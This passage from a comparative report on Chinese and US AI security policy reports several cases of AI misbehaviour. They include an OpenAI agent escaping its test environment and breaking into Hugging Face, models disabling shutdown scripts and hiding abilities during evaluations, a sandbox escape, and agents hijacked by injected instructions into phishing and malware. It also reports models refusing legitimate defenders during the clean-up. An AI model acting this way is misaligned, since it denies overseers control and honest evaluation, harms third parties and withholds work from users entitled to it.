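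A survey of a rare-earth deposit could fall into any of these categories. If the state has classified it, the geologist may not put it on an internet-connected computer, let alone into a chatbot. If a regulator has designated it as important data, the mining company can process it in China but needs a security assessment by the CAC before sending it abroad, which includes typing it into an American chatbot. If it is only a trade secret, the company may upload it at its own risk, but doing so could weaken its claim in court, since a trade secret has to be something the owner tried to protect.

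"Important data" is the hardest category for companies to apply because its definition could cover so much. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat their data as important for export purposes only if the authorities have notified them or published a designation. This was a significant concession to business, and it suggests that the government does not want to lock up all company data. The chatbot standard also covers trade secrets, in its class of commercial violations.

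### What Chinese officials may use

The Chinese government wants its staff to use AI but restricts which systems they can use. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* for government departments. For general tasks such as drafting documents and answering questions, the guidelines permit only models on file with the regulator, which in practice excludes Claude and GPT. They encourage departments to explore AI agents but require them to prevent leaks of state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information. County governments should normally share the systems of the level above instead of building their own.

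OpenClaw, an Austrian developer's open-source agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts, spread very quickly in China. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some staff had to report existing installations so that their employers could check and perhaps remove them. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some of the bans also covered personal phones on the company's network.

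The industry ministry's public advice was more detailed. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese research centre's weekly digest, summarises the ministry's warnings for four settings. In offices, an attacker could use a compromised component to get into the company's internal network. Software developers could leak details of their systems, people using a personal assistant could lose private information, and traders could lose control of their accounts. The digest also reports that local governments across the country were announcing policies to support OpenClaw that same week.

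Beijing therefore objected to what the program could reach on an office computer, and its objection doesn't seem to have depended on where the program came from. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* describes users whose agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders, and who called themselves "lobster victims" after OpenClaw's mascot.

### The same rule in Washington

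On 30 March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the US National Archives that sets rules for handling classified information, sent federal agencies a notice about AI. Under ISOO (2026), staff may not enter classified or "controlled unclassified" information into an AI system connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, unless the system meets the standards for such material. Controlled unclassified information is sensitive but not classified, much like China's work secrets. The rule applies equally to ChatGPT and Chinese chatbots.

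American officials break this kind of rule too. In mid-July 2025, the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1360*. CISA helps protect federal networks from hackers. The files were marked "for official use only", and an internal review found that none was classified. ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* notes that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, blocked ChatGPT for its other employees at the time. They had an in-house chatbot, DHSChat, and most of the department's AI tools keep documents inside federal networks, according to ClearanceJobs.

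Li and Gottumukkala made nearly the same mistake, though Li's material was classified. The underlying rule is almost the same in both countries, but Beijing treats employee carelessness as a security issue more than Washington does. China's civilian spy agency publicises such errors on social media and gives readers a hotline for reporting suspicious behaviour, while the American notice came from a little-known archives office.

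Other governments share this worry. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) lists data leaks first among five AI risks, ahead of cyberattacks and misinformation, and gives trade secrets as an example of what organisations could lose.

### Chinese apps on American government devices

American restrictions on Chinese apps started with TikTok, which Congress banned from federal devices in December 2022. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Texas banned it from state devices within days, and New York and Virginia soon followed. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's models from its systems.

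The argument for these bans is that Beijing could obtain users' conversations with DeepSeek. American officials assume this because the company's privacy policy states that it stores users' data in China, where the intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese official could make a similar argument about ChatGPT, since the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data that American providers hold abroad.

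There is good evidence that DeepSeek handled data badly. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without users' consent. The evidence that Beijing reads the chats is weaker. A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but the US government did not publish proof.

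Banning DeepSeek's app is easier to justify on these grounds than banning its models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (their trained parameters), so an American company can run a copy on its own servers without sending any data to China. In 2025, Microsoft hosted DeepSeek's R1 model for its cloud customers while forbidding its own employees to use the app.

Running the model locally still leaves some risks to data. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it used malicious instructions to try to hijack agents built on them. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to follow these instructions than agents using American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Any hacker could exploit this weakness, including one with no connection to China.

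### Americans' data in bulk

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data is the nearest American equivalent to China's controls on exporting data. It stems from an order that Joe Biden signed in February 2024, and it took effect in April 2025 under Donald Trump, who kept it but revoked Biden's main order on AI. The rule restricts transactions that give six "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to large sets of personal data. The six are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

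| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

The rule covers some data about the government in any amount, such as the locations of devices near listed sensitive sites. It bans the sale of covered data to these countries outright. Contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are allowed if the company meets security requirements, unless they involve human genomes or similar biological data. Neither removing people's names nor encrypting the data exempts a dataset.

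In one of the Justice Department's examples, an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and the chatbot can reproduce those records if someone asks in the right way. Selling the parent company a subscription to the chatbot would then count as selling it the data. The Justice Department treats extracting data from a model as a separate legal problem, although stealing the original database would probably be easier.

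An American who types their own medical history into DeepSeek's app is well below the rule's thresholds. The rule is meant to stop a foreign government from assembling a picture of the population, for instance by combining location and debt records to find soldiers it could blackmail. Chen's warning about AI profiling rests on the same reasoning. So does Beijing Daily's *警惕“无感”泄密！这几个场景要注意* (2026), which warns Chinese officials that harmless pieces of public information can reveal a secret when combined.

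China's thresholds are partly similar. A company needs a security assessment before it exports sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people in a year, or other personal information about a million or more. But the Chinese rule applies to exports to any country, while the American rule applies to named adversaries. Comparative research finds that the two sides overlap least on privacy, yet both governments treat personal data as a security asset.

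### Copying the model

The theft of AI models themselves is a much more prominent fear in Washington than in China. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer couldn't switch it off. In 2024, RAND researchers identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights. The AI Action Plan calls for government and developers to work together against hackers and disloyal insiders, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure the weights of unreleased models.

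The best-known incidents did not involve the theft of model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with Chinese start-ups, Ding had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software, but no model weights. In April, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), outsiders gained unauthorized access through a contractor to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity. They could use the model, which is serious for a hacking tool, but they didn't take a copy of it.

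American companies complain more often about distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models.

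Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000, or roughly 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the company Washington usually focuses on. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's output, though the web pages it collected contained some. Anthropic competes with all three companies and favours tighter controls on China, so it is not a neutral source, but fake accounts on that scale would be hard to explain as ordinary use.

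It is less clear whether distillation is theft. It breaks the American companies' terms of service, and it may let a competitor cheaply reproduce abilities that were expensive to develop, which would undercut the chip export controls. But nobody takes a file, and the developer still has its model. American AI companies have also trained on other people's writing without permission, and many authors have sued them for it.

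According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies reached Claude partly through commercial proxy services that resell access. These are the same kind of business as the relay stations that worry the Ministry of State Security. The ministry worries about the questions that Chinese users send out through a relay, while Anthropic and the White House worry about the answers that come back.

Chinese developers have less reason to fear that their model weights will be stolen, since many of them publish theirs. But Beijing does care about losing AI technology. In January 2026 its Commerce Ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with export rules.

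| What is at stake | Whom Beijing guards against | Whom Washington guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Official secrets | Foreign spies and careless staff | Foreign spies and careless staff |
| Company data | Foreign spies, relay operators, unapproved exporters | Chinese hackers and insiders |
| Personal data | Companies that misuse it or export it without approval | Six named countries, above all China |
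| AI models | Foreign buyers of Chinese technology | Chinese developers, hackers and insiders |

### Have the feared leaks happened?

People have put confidential material into chatbots. The OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026) records the standard corporate example, in which Samsung engineers uploaded source code and internal documents to ChatGPT in 2023. Samsung lost control of the files, but there is no public sign that a competitor saw them.

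The Chinese cases with proven damage mostly involve older technology. CCTV News's *涉密电脑违规联网遭境外间谍窃密，涉事人员被判刑* (2026) reports that an employee surnamed Tang connected a classified laptop to the internet, and foreign spies installed malware and took dozens of secret files. A court sentenced Tang to two and a half years in prison. Global Times (2025) reports that attackers obtained 127 classified documents that someone had put through a scanning app over three years. The ministry chooses which cases to publish, and it might keep the worst AI leak secret. Still, an agency that wants to frighten officials away from chatbots has good reason to publicise a case in which a foreign spy service got secrets out of one.

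Figures from the security industry suggest a larger role for AI. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS examined 48 "typical" data breaches around the world in 2025 and linked 21 directly to AI. The proportion means little, because NSFOCUS chose the 48 itself and sells protection against such breaches. The causes listed in its *The Escalating AI Security Threat in the Cloud* are more useful. They include badly configured cloud servers, AI components with too much access, and prompt injection. Any of these could expose a secret that an employee never pasted into a chatbot, particularly if the employee has given an agent free access to the office computer.

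## Do the two governments see cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control alike?

Both governments name all three dangers in official documents, often in similar terms. They differ more in how they test models for them. American testers mostly try to measure what a model enables people to do, while Chinese testers have mostly checked whether its answers contain forbidden content. That difference has narrowed since 2025, especially on cyberattacks.

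### A question about a toxic chemical

Suppose someone with no training in chemistry asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas.

An American tester would want to know how much the chatbot adds to what this person could already do. This is usually called "uplift", which Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, defines as the amplification of harmful capabilities. To measure it, testers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. One group has only the internet, while the other also has the model, often without its safeguards. Each volunteer writes a plan but doesn't carry it out, and specialists grade the plans. If 20 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second produce a workable plan, the model adds little. If the second figure is 60 percent, the model adds enough to be a problem for its developer.

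Most published trials have concerned biological weapons. In OpenAI's January 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, volunteers with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that they were needed.

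Under China's national standard, a company preparing to launch a chatbot has testers mark each answer as acceptable or not based on its content. A recipe for poison would presumably count as prohibited, even if university libraries already hold the same recipe. One state-linked Chinese benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography. The grouping makes sense for a regulator because Chinese law restricts all three, but a score built this way can count a betting tip and help with a nerve agent as one failure each.

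| Case | Content check | Uplift test |
|---|---|---|
| A blunt request for a recipe that is already in textbooks | Catches it | Counts it as little added danger |
| Twenty innocent-looking questions about equipment, suppliers and failed attempts | Probably misses it, because each answer is acceptable on its own | Can catch it, because specialists grade the whole plan |
| A poisoner who needs only a common household product | Catches it if the request is plain | Mostly misses it, because the model adds so little |
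| A downloaded copy of the model whose refusals someone has removed | Misses it | Can catch it, if the testers remove the refusals too |

Uplift also depends on the baseline, which changes over time. If testers compare each new model with the internet plus last year's models, each small increase could pass even though together they add up to a large one. The trials are also slow and expensive, whereas a company can put thousands of questions to a chatbot overnight.

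Both countries use more than one method. American companies also train their models to refuse such requests, and Chinese experts use the concept of uplift. In the Brookings collection, the Chinese contributor Qi Haotian puts uplift first among five dimensions of the risk, which also include the speed of harm and the difficulty of tracing the culprit. Qi argues that the worst dangers come from combinations, such as an AI tool for biological design used where laboratory oversight is weak, which testing the model alone wouldn't reveal.

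### Weapons in Chinese policy

In April 2025, TC260 turned its 2024 chatbot rules into a national standard and dropped their clause on biological and chemical weapons. Five months later, it published its fullest treatment of the subject yet in Framework 2.0. The topic had moved from requirements for companies to guidance, which has less force but covers more of the drafters' concerns.

In Framework 2.0, TC260 warns that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training inevitably gives models knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. TC260 is particularly concerned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents as it answers, because extremists and terrorists could use it to gather what they need.

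One of its remedies is to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of the training data. Unlike with a refusal, a clever prompt can't get around this, because the model never learned the information. But this doesn't solve the retrieval problem TC260 just described, since the system can still look up documents that weren't in its training data. It may also be hard to remove dangerous chemistry without removing chemistry that drug companies need.

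Chinese diplomats and central government bodies have also addressed the subject. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu warned the UN Security Council about terrorist misuse of AI, AI Safety in China reported. A government white paper on arms control that November discussed AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses. It appears to have been the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that risk explicitly, according to AI Safety in China. Shortly before the white paper, China and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held a joint workshop on chemical safety and AI.

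Both governments worry that AI could help terrorists, criminals or untrained individuals with weapons of mass destruction, and neither describes the other government as the likely user. The US government has more experience measuring this danger, but its newest testing scheme, in the June 2026 executive order, covers only cyber capabilities. At about the same time, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the heads of major AI companies published a letter warning that AI could erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons.

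### How Mythos changed minds in Washington

The Trump administration took office opposed to restrictions on frontier developers. One ChinaFile contributor traces its shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and said the model was too destabilising for cybersecurity to release publicly. It gave a small group of organisations access for defensive work and later added 150 more. Members of the administration began to say some regulation might be prudent, and the order on voluntary testing before release followed in June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of making sure that "nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models".

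Earlier warnings about biological weapons did not have this effect on the administration, probably in part because the risk is harder to demonstrate. A company can show an official a flaw that its model found in widely used software, and the official's own engineers can confirm it, but nobody can safely give a similar demonstration with a pathogen.

In July, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from its test environment and, without anyone ordering it to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for download (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The usual distinction in English between safety and security doesn't help much with this case, because an engineering failure led to an attack.

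American models' safeguards also hindered the clean-up. When Hugging Face asked leading American models to analyse data from the break-in, they refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI). According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and OpenAI had built protections into GPT-5.6 Sol to block cyber work. The companies had reason to be cautious, since attackers had previously fooled models by posing as defenders. But like a Chinese content check, these safeguards denied help to a legitimate user because the request looked forbidden.

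It is hard to tell how much the July break-in changed official policy, because the testing order came before it. Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, a summary of a New York Times article, describes American companies, employees and policymakers discussing stronger safeguards, including ways to shut down powerful systems and proposals to slow development. Trump opposed a slowdown. Lee reports that in September he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

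By late November Trump's tone had changed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super", and reports, without much detail, that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". These statements and the White House's demand that frontier developers hire external safety auditors suggest that the administration now accepts checks on the most capable models but still rejects a slower pace of development.

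### Beijing's response to American cyber models

Mythos prompted both alarm in China and a wish to have such a model, though Beijing's official reaction was quiet. Chinese officials asked for access to the model and didn't get it, according to ChinaFile. Chinese cybersecurity contractors admitted they had nothing comparable to use in responding to an attack. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, said the winners would be the first to build new offensive and defensive systems using agents and computing power.

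In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, more bluntly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, in the article that put political security first among six AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Bessent worried that the wrong people would get these models, whereas Chen worried about those who already had them. Both concerns are understandable. An American company had decided who could use Mythos to find holes in their own defences, and Beijing could not get access.

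TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework the day after Chen's article, and treated cyberattacks less as an American threat. It lists three ways in which AI makes them worse:

- Attack skills spread, because people can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language.
- Defences based on fixed rules fall behind, and uneven AI development upsets the balance of security in cyberspace.
- An agent with a legitimate task may break the rules and attack another system without anyone having intended it.

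The second item probably alludes to the American lead. The third resembles what happened at Hugging Face. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 refers, without naming a company, to industry reports of models that escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

Chinese testing on cyberattacks has also become more like American testing. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), one of CAICT's concerns was how often non-professionals succeeded in generating complete attack code. That is close to measuring uplift, which would also require knowing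 how often the same people succeed without the model.

### Loss of control in official statements

At the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. Since then, the Chinese government has written about this danger more often and in more detail than the US federal government.

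The Chinese descriptions have become more concrete each year. According to The Straits Times, the first framework, in 2024, said nobody could rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Its appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a control system at critical stages so that humans keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer note that the appendix also proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

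A circuit breaker automatically cuts the power when the current gets too high. The equivalent for AI might suspend an agent's access to a payment system after a burst of unusual transfers, while one-click control would let a human operator stop the agent by hand. Both work only if the system stops. In version 3.0, TC260 describes reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of models that hid their abilities when they detected an evaluation. It lists such behaviour among the flaws of current models, whereas in 2024 it had put loss of control last, under ethics.

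In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued more practical guidelines on agents, which name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. A draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require agent providers to offer a way to revoke an agent's authority and terminate the agent, according to ChinaFile, but the draft has no official status.

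China's leaders have used similar language. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, although others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

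The closest US federal statements are the single sentence in the 2026 threat assessment and the June memorandum on AI systems for national security agencies. State law is stronger than either. Zhang and colleagues note that California's SB 53 covers loss of control and requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind when calling for "human control". For the Party, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control, so the phrase could reflect concern about either runaway systems or political authority. The technical passages in TC260's framework are better evidence of concern about runaway systems, because a disabled shutdown script is a problem whoever is in charge.

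### Who tests the models?

The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's official counterpart to the American and British testing institutes, does not test models. It started in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it also advised the government. It is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

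The association gives scientists who worry about catastrophic risks, such as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, a better platform. It also lets Beijing take part in discussions abroad without imposing new tests on developers at home. Singer and colleagues suspect the government supported it mainly for this international role. Several of its members test models themselves, although outsiders sometimes find it hard to judge the quality of their work.

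| Organisation | Work on dangerous capabilities | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US government) | Tests American models by voluntary agreement and evaluates foreign ones | Reports on several Chinese models |
| CAICT (government-affiliated, China) | Tested fifteen code-writing models for help with attacks | A report in November 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Wrote a framework with warning levels and limits for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks | The framework |
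| China AI Safety and Development Association | None of its own | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek (company, China) | Reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence | No results |

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Under the framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work continues. If it crosses a "red line", for example by making it easier to acquire harmful biological agents, the developer may have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public. The framework is similar to the safety frameworks of American companies, but Chinese developers are free to ignore it.

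Seventeen Chinese companies pledged in December 2024 to test their models before release. An updated version in July 2025, which five more companies signed, added the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". Lee argues that a Chinese developer still has more reason to worry about breaking the rules on political content, which could endanger the whole business, than about some future capability threshold. A company with a limited number of testers will probably give priority to testing for political content.

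Zhang and colleagues propose changing those incentives by making catastrophic-risk tests and published safety policies compulsory. They see the national standard as a useful precedent because it shows that Chinese regulators are willing to set numerical thresholds. In the US, even California's law lets companies choose how to assess their models and only requires them to describe what they do.

Chinese models are now capable enough for these gaps to matter. In August 2026 AI Safety in China reported that Concordia's indices of frontier risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The same month, researchers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Thorbecke attributes the finding to the American company Frontier Security, and The Straits Times reports that the sandbox was from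 Britain's AI Security Institute. The incident was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as a problem with American models.

### Does Beijing think AI is manageable?

A common view is that Chinese officials regard advanced AI as an ordinary technology that good administration can handle. CNA's report on China's preparations (2026) says they see it as "powerful but governable," and Business Report describes a general belief that the benefits outweigh the risks. Much evidence supports this view. Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, and the State Council wants more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to Lee, the Chinese experts who focus on frontier risks have far less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries.

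Some people in the industry give a simpler explanation, that Chinese developers haven't yet built anything frightening enough. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating, and suggested that developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke objects that accelerating is the wrong answer in both countries, and points to a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy".

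The *Qiushi* article and the passages on shutdown scripts are evidence that Beijing sees something unusual in AI. Chinese universities, government laboratories and companies are also doing more research on what models and agents can do, according to Business Report, after years of focusing mainly on content.

An official can believe that a technology might kill a great many people and also that the state can keep it under control, as most governments with nuclear power stations do. *Qiushi* did not call for slower development, and Trump has not either. He wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The clearest disagreement over the pace of development in 2026 had both governments on one side and some of the people who build the models in America on the other.

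### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight release is the best test of how seriously Beijing takes these dangers, because Chinese companies depend on it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user and repair a safeguard for everyone at once. A developer can't do any of this with a downloaded copy, or recall it, and whoever has the copy can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the popularity of Chinese models as exposing the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls.

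TC260 accepts most of this in version 3.0. It warns that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their rules, users can't adjust those rules, and the models handle context poorly. Hugging Face's experience in July is an example of the last problem.

Chinese commentators used that episode to their advantage. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models aren't inherently safer. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, drew a similar lesson and called for defenders everywhere to have powerful models without restrictions. The case shows that refusals can hurt defenders, but not that open models are safer overall, since an attacker can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

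Beijing's support for open models appears to have limits. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent as Chinese models caught up with the frontier. In September, version 3.0 set out prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This is guidance, and a criminal is unlikely to follow it. AI Safety in China also reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. This approach gives a developer time to find problems before the weights are released, and is a more practical precaution than telling users what not to do.

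Washington has not rejected open weights either. The AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release such models, partly to keep the rest of the world from relying on Chinese ones. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that, in November 2026, the Trump administration was considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. Such a rule could let a bank's customers know which country its chatbot came from, but it wouldn't affect a hacker who had already downloaded the same model.

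## How does each government treat job losses and social unrest?

Both governments expect people to lose jobs to AI, but both want more workplaces to use it. American officials mostly discuss how losing a job affects the worker, or how an untrained workforce affects the country's competitiveness. Chinese officials discuss these effects too, but they also treat mass unemployment as a danger to social stability. In October 2026, they brought AI into the government's system for preventing mass unemployment.

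### What "social stability" means in China

Chinese officials use "social stability" (*shehui wending*) to mean roughly the absence of organised disorder, such as strikes, street protests and crowds petitioning government offices. The Party believes that both its own rule and economic growth depend on stability. In February 1989, Deng Xiaoping told US President George H. W. Bush that China's need for stability overrode everything else, and the army crushed the Tiananmen protests that June.

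Unemployment falls under this heading because laid-off workers have protested before. State-owned companies shed tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century, and in 2002 large crowds of them demonstrated for weeks in the north-eastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang. Job losses are therefore a much greater concern when many people lose their jobs together. If AI replaces ten accountants in ten different cities, each has a labour dispute, but if driverless cars take most of the fares from a city's taxi drivers in one summer, the local government has to worry about a blockade. In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan asked the authorities to limit Baidu's driverless taxis because drivers were losing their livelihoods.

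China's labour market gives officials more reason to worry. *New policies seek to boost employment* (Li, 2026) reported that urban unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in 2025. But nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find a job in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

### From one vague sentence to a policy

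TC260's 2024 framework mentions employment vaguely, under threats to the traditional social order, and doesn't predict job losses. A year later, Framework 2.0 addressed the issue in economic terms, predicting "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", in the translation that Sheehan and Singer quote.

In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised a document on AI and jobs, and Qiu Chaoyi (2026) reassured readers in a state-media commentary that earlier technologies had created more work than they destroyed. In June the State Council issued a five-year employment plan, which The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* describes as a political hedge behind the AI build-out. The plan orders officials to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys. It also sets a target of 10 million subsidised training places a year,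 though not all are for people displaced by AI.

The promised document came out on 23 October. In it, the State Council's General Office (2026) calls employment the most basic issue of people's livelihood and sets out 18 tasks. These are the ones that bear most directly on job losses:

- Companies should use AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.
- Officials should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries.
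- Companies are encouraged to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.
- When officials review certain AI projects that need market access and could cause large job losses, they should assess the employment risk at the same time.
- Governments should include AI in their existing mechanism for large-scale unemployment and prepare contingency plans.

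The last task is the clearest link between AI and social stability, but it is a fairly mild case of securitisation. It involves officials sharing data, consulting each other and planning, which they could do without exceptional powers.

The document is also soft law. In the legal analysis *人工智能就业风险审查*, Zhang Ying (2026) points out that the document creates no binding duty for companies, doesn't define a "large" employment shock and has no penalties. Zhang expects more detailed rules within a year or two. For now, a city could presumably buy driverless buses even after finding that they pose a serious risk to its drivers' jobs.

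### The plan to put AI everywhere

The Chinese government must weigh its caution about jobs against AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 plan to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan set the 90 percent adoption target for 2030. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* notes that it also called for more training and better assessment of employment risks.

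According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), more than 30 percent of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) already used AI by the end of 2025, and new AI-related job postings on one recruitment platform rose by 789 percent in a year. Without the starting number of postings, it is hard to judge whether the new jobs could replace the old ones.

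A retraining plan at JD.com, a rich retail and delivery company with a reputation to protect, gives a better idea of the scale of the problem. JD expects robots to replace its couriers eventually, so it plans to send 700,000 frontline workers to vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots. But Zhang writes that robot maintenance will probably employ only about 10,000 of them, or one in seventy.

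The General Office responds to the conflict by promoting both aims. The first four of its 18 tasks are about creating jobs with AI, partly through AI Plus itself. But Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that a government can't set out to dominate these industries and then be shocked when employers use the technology to replace people.

### Can a company dismiss someone because of AI?

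Chinese courts and arbitrators have given displaced workers more immediate help than the October document has. Most of the disputes concern a clause in the Labour Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. The usual examples are a relocation or a merger. The employer must also have tried and failed to agree with the worker on a change to the contract.

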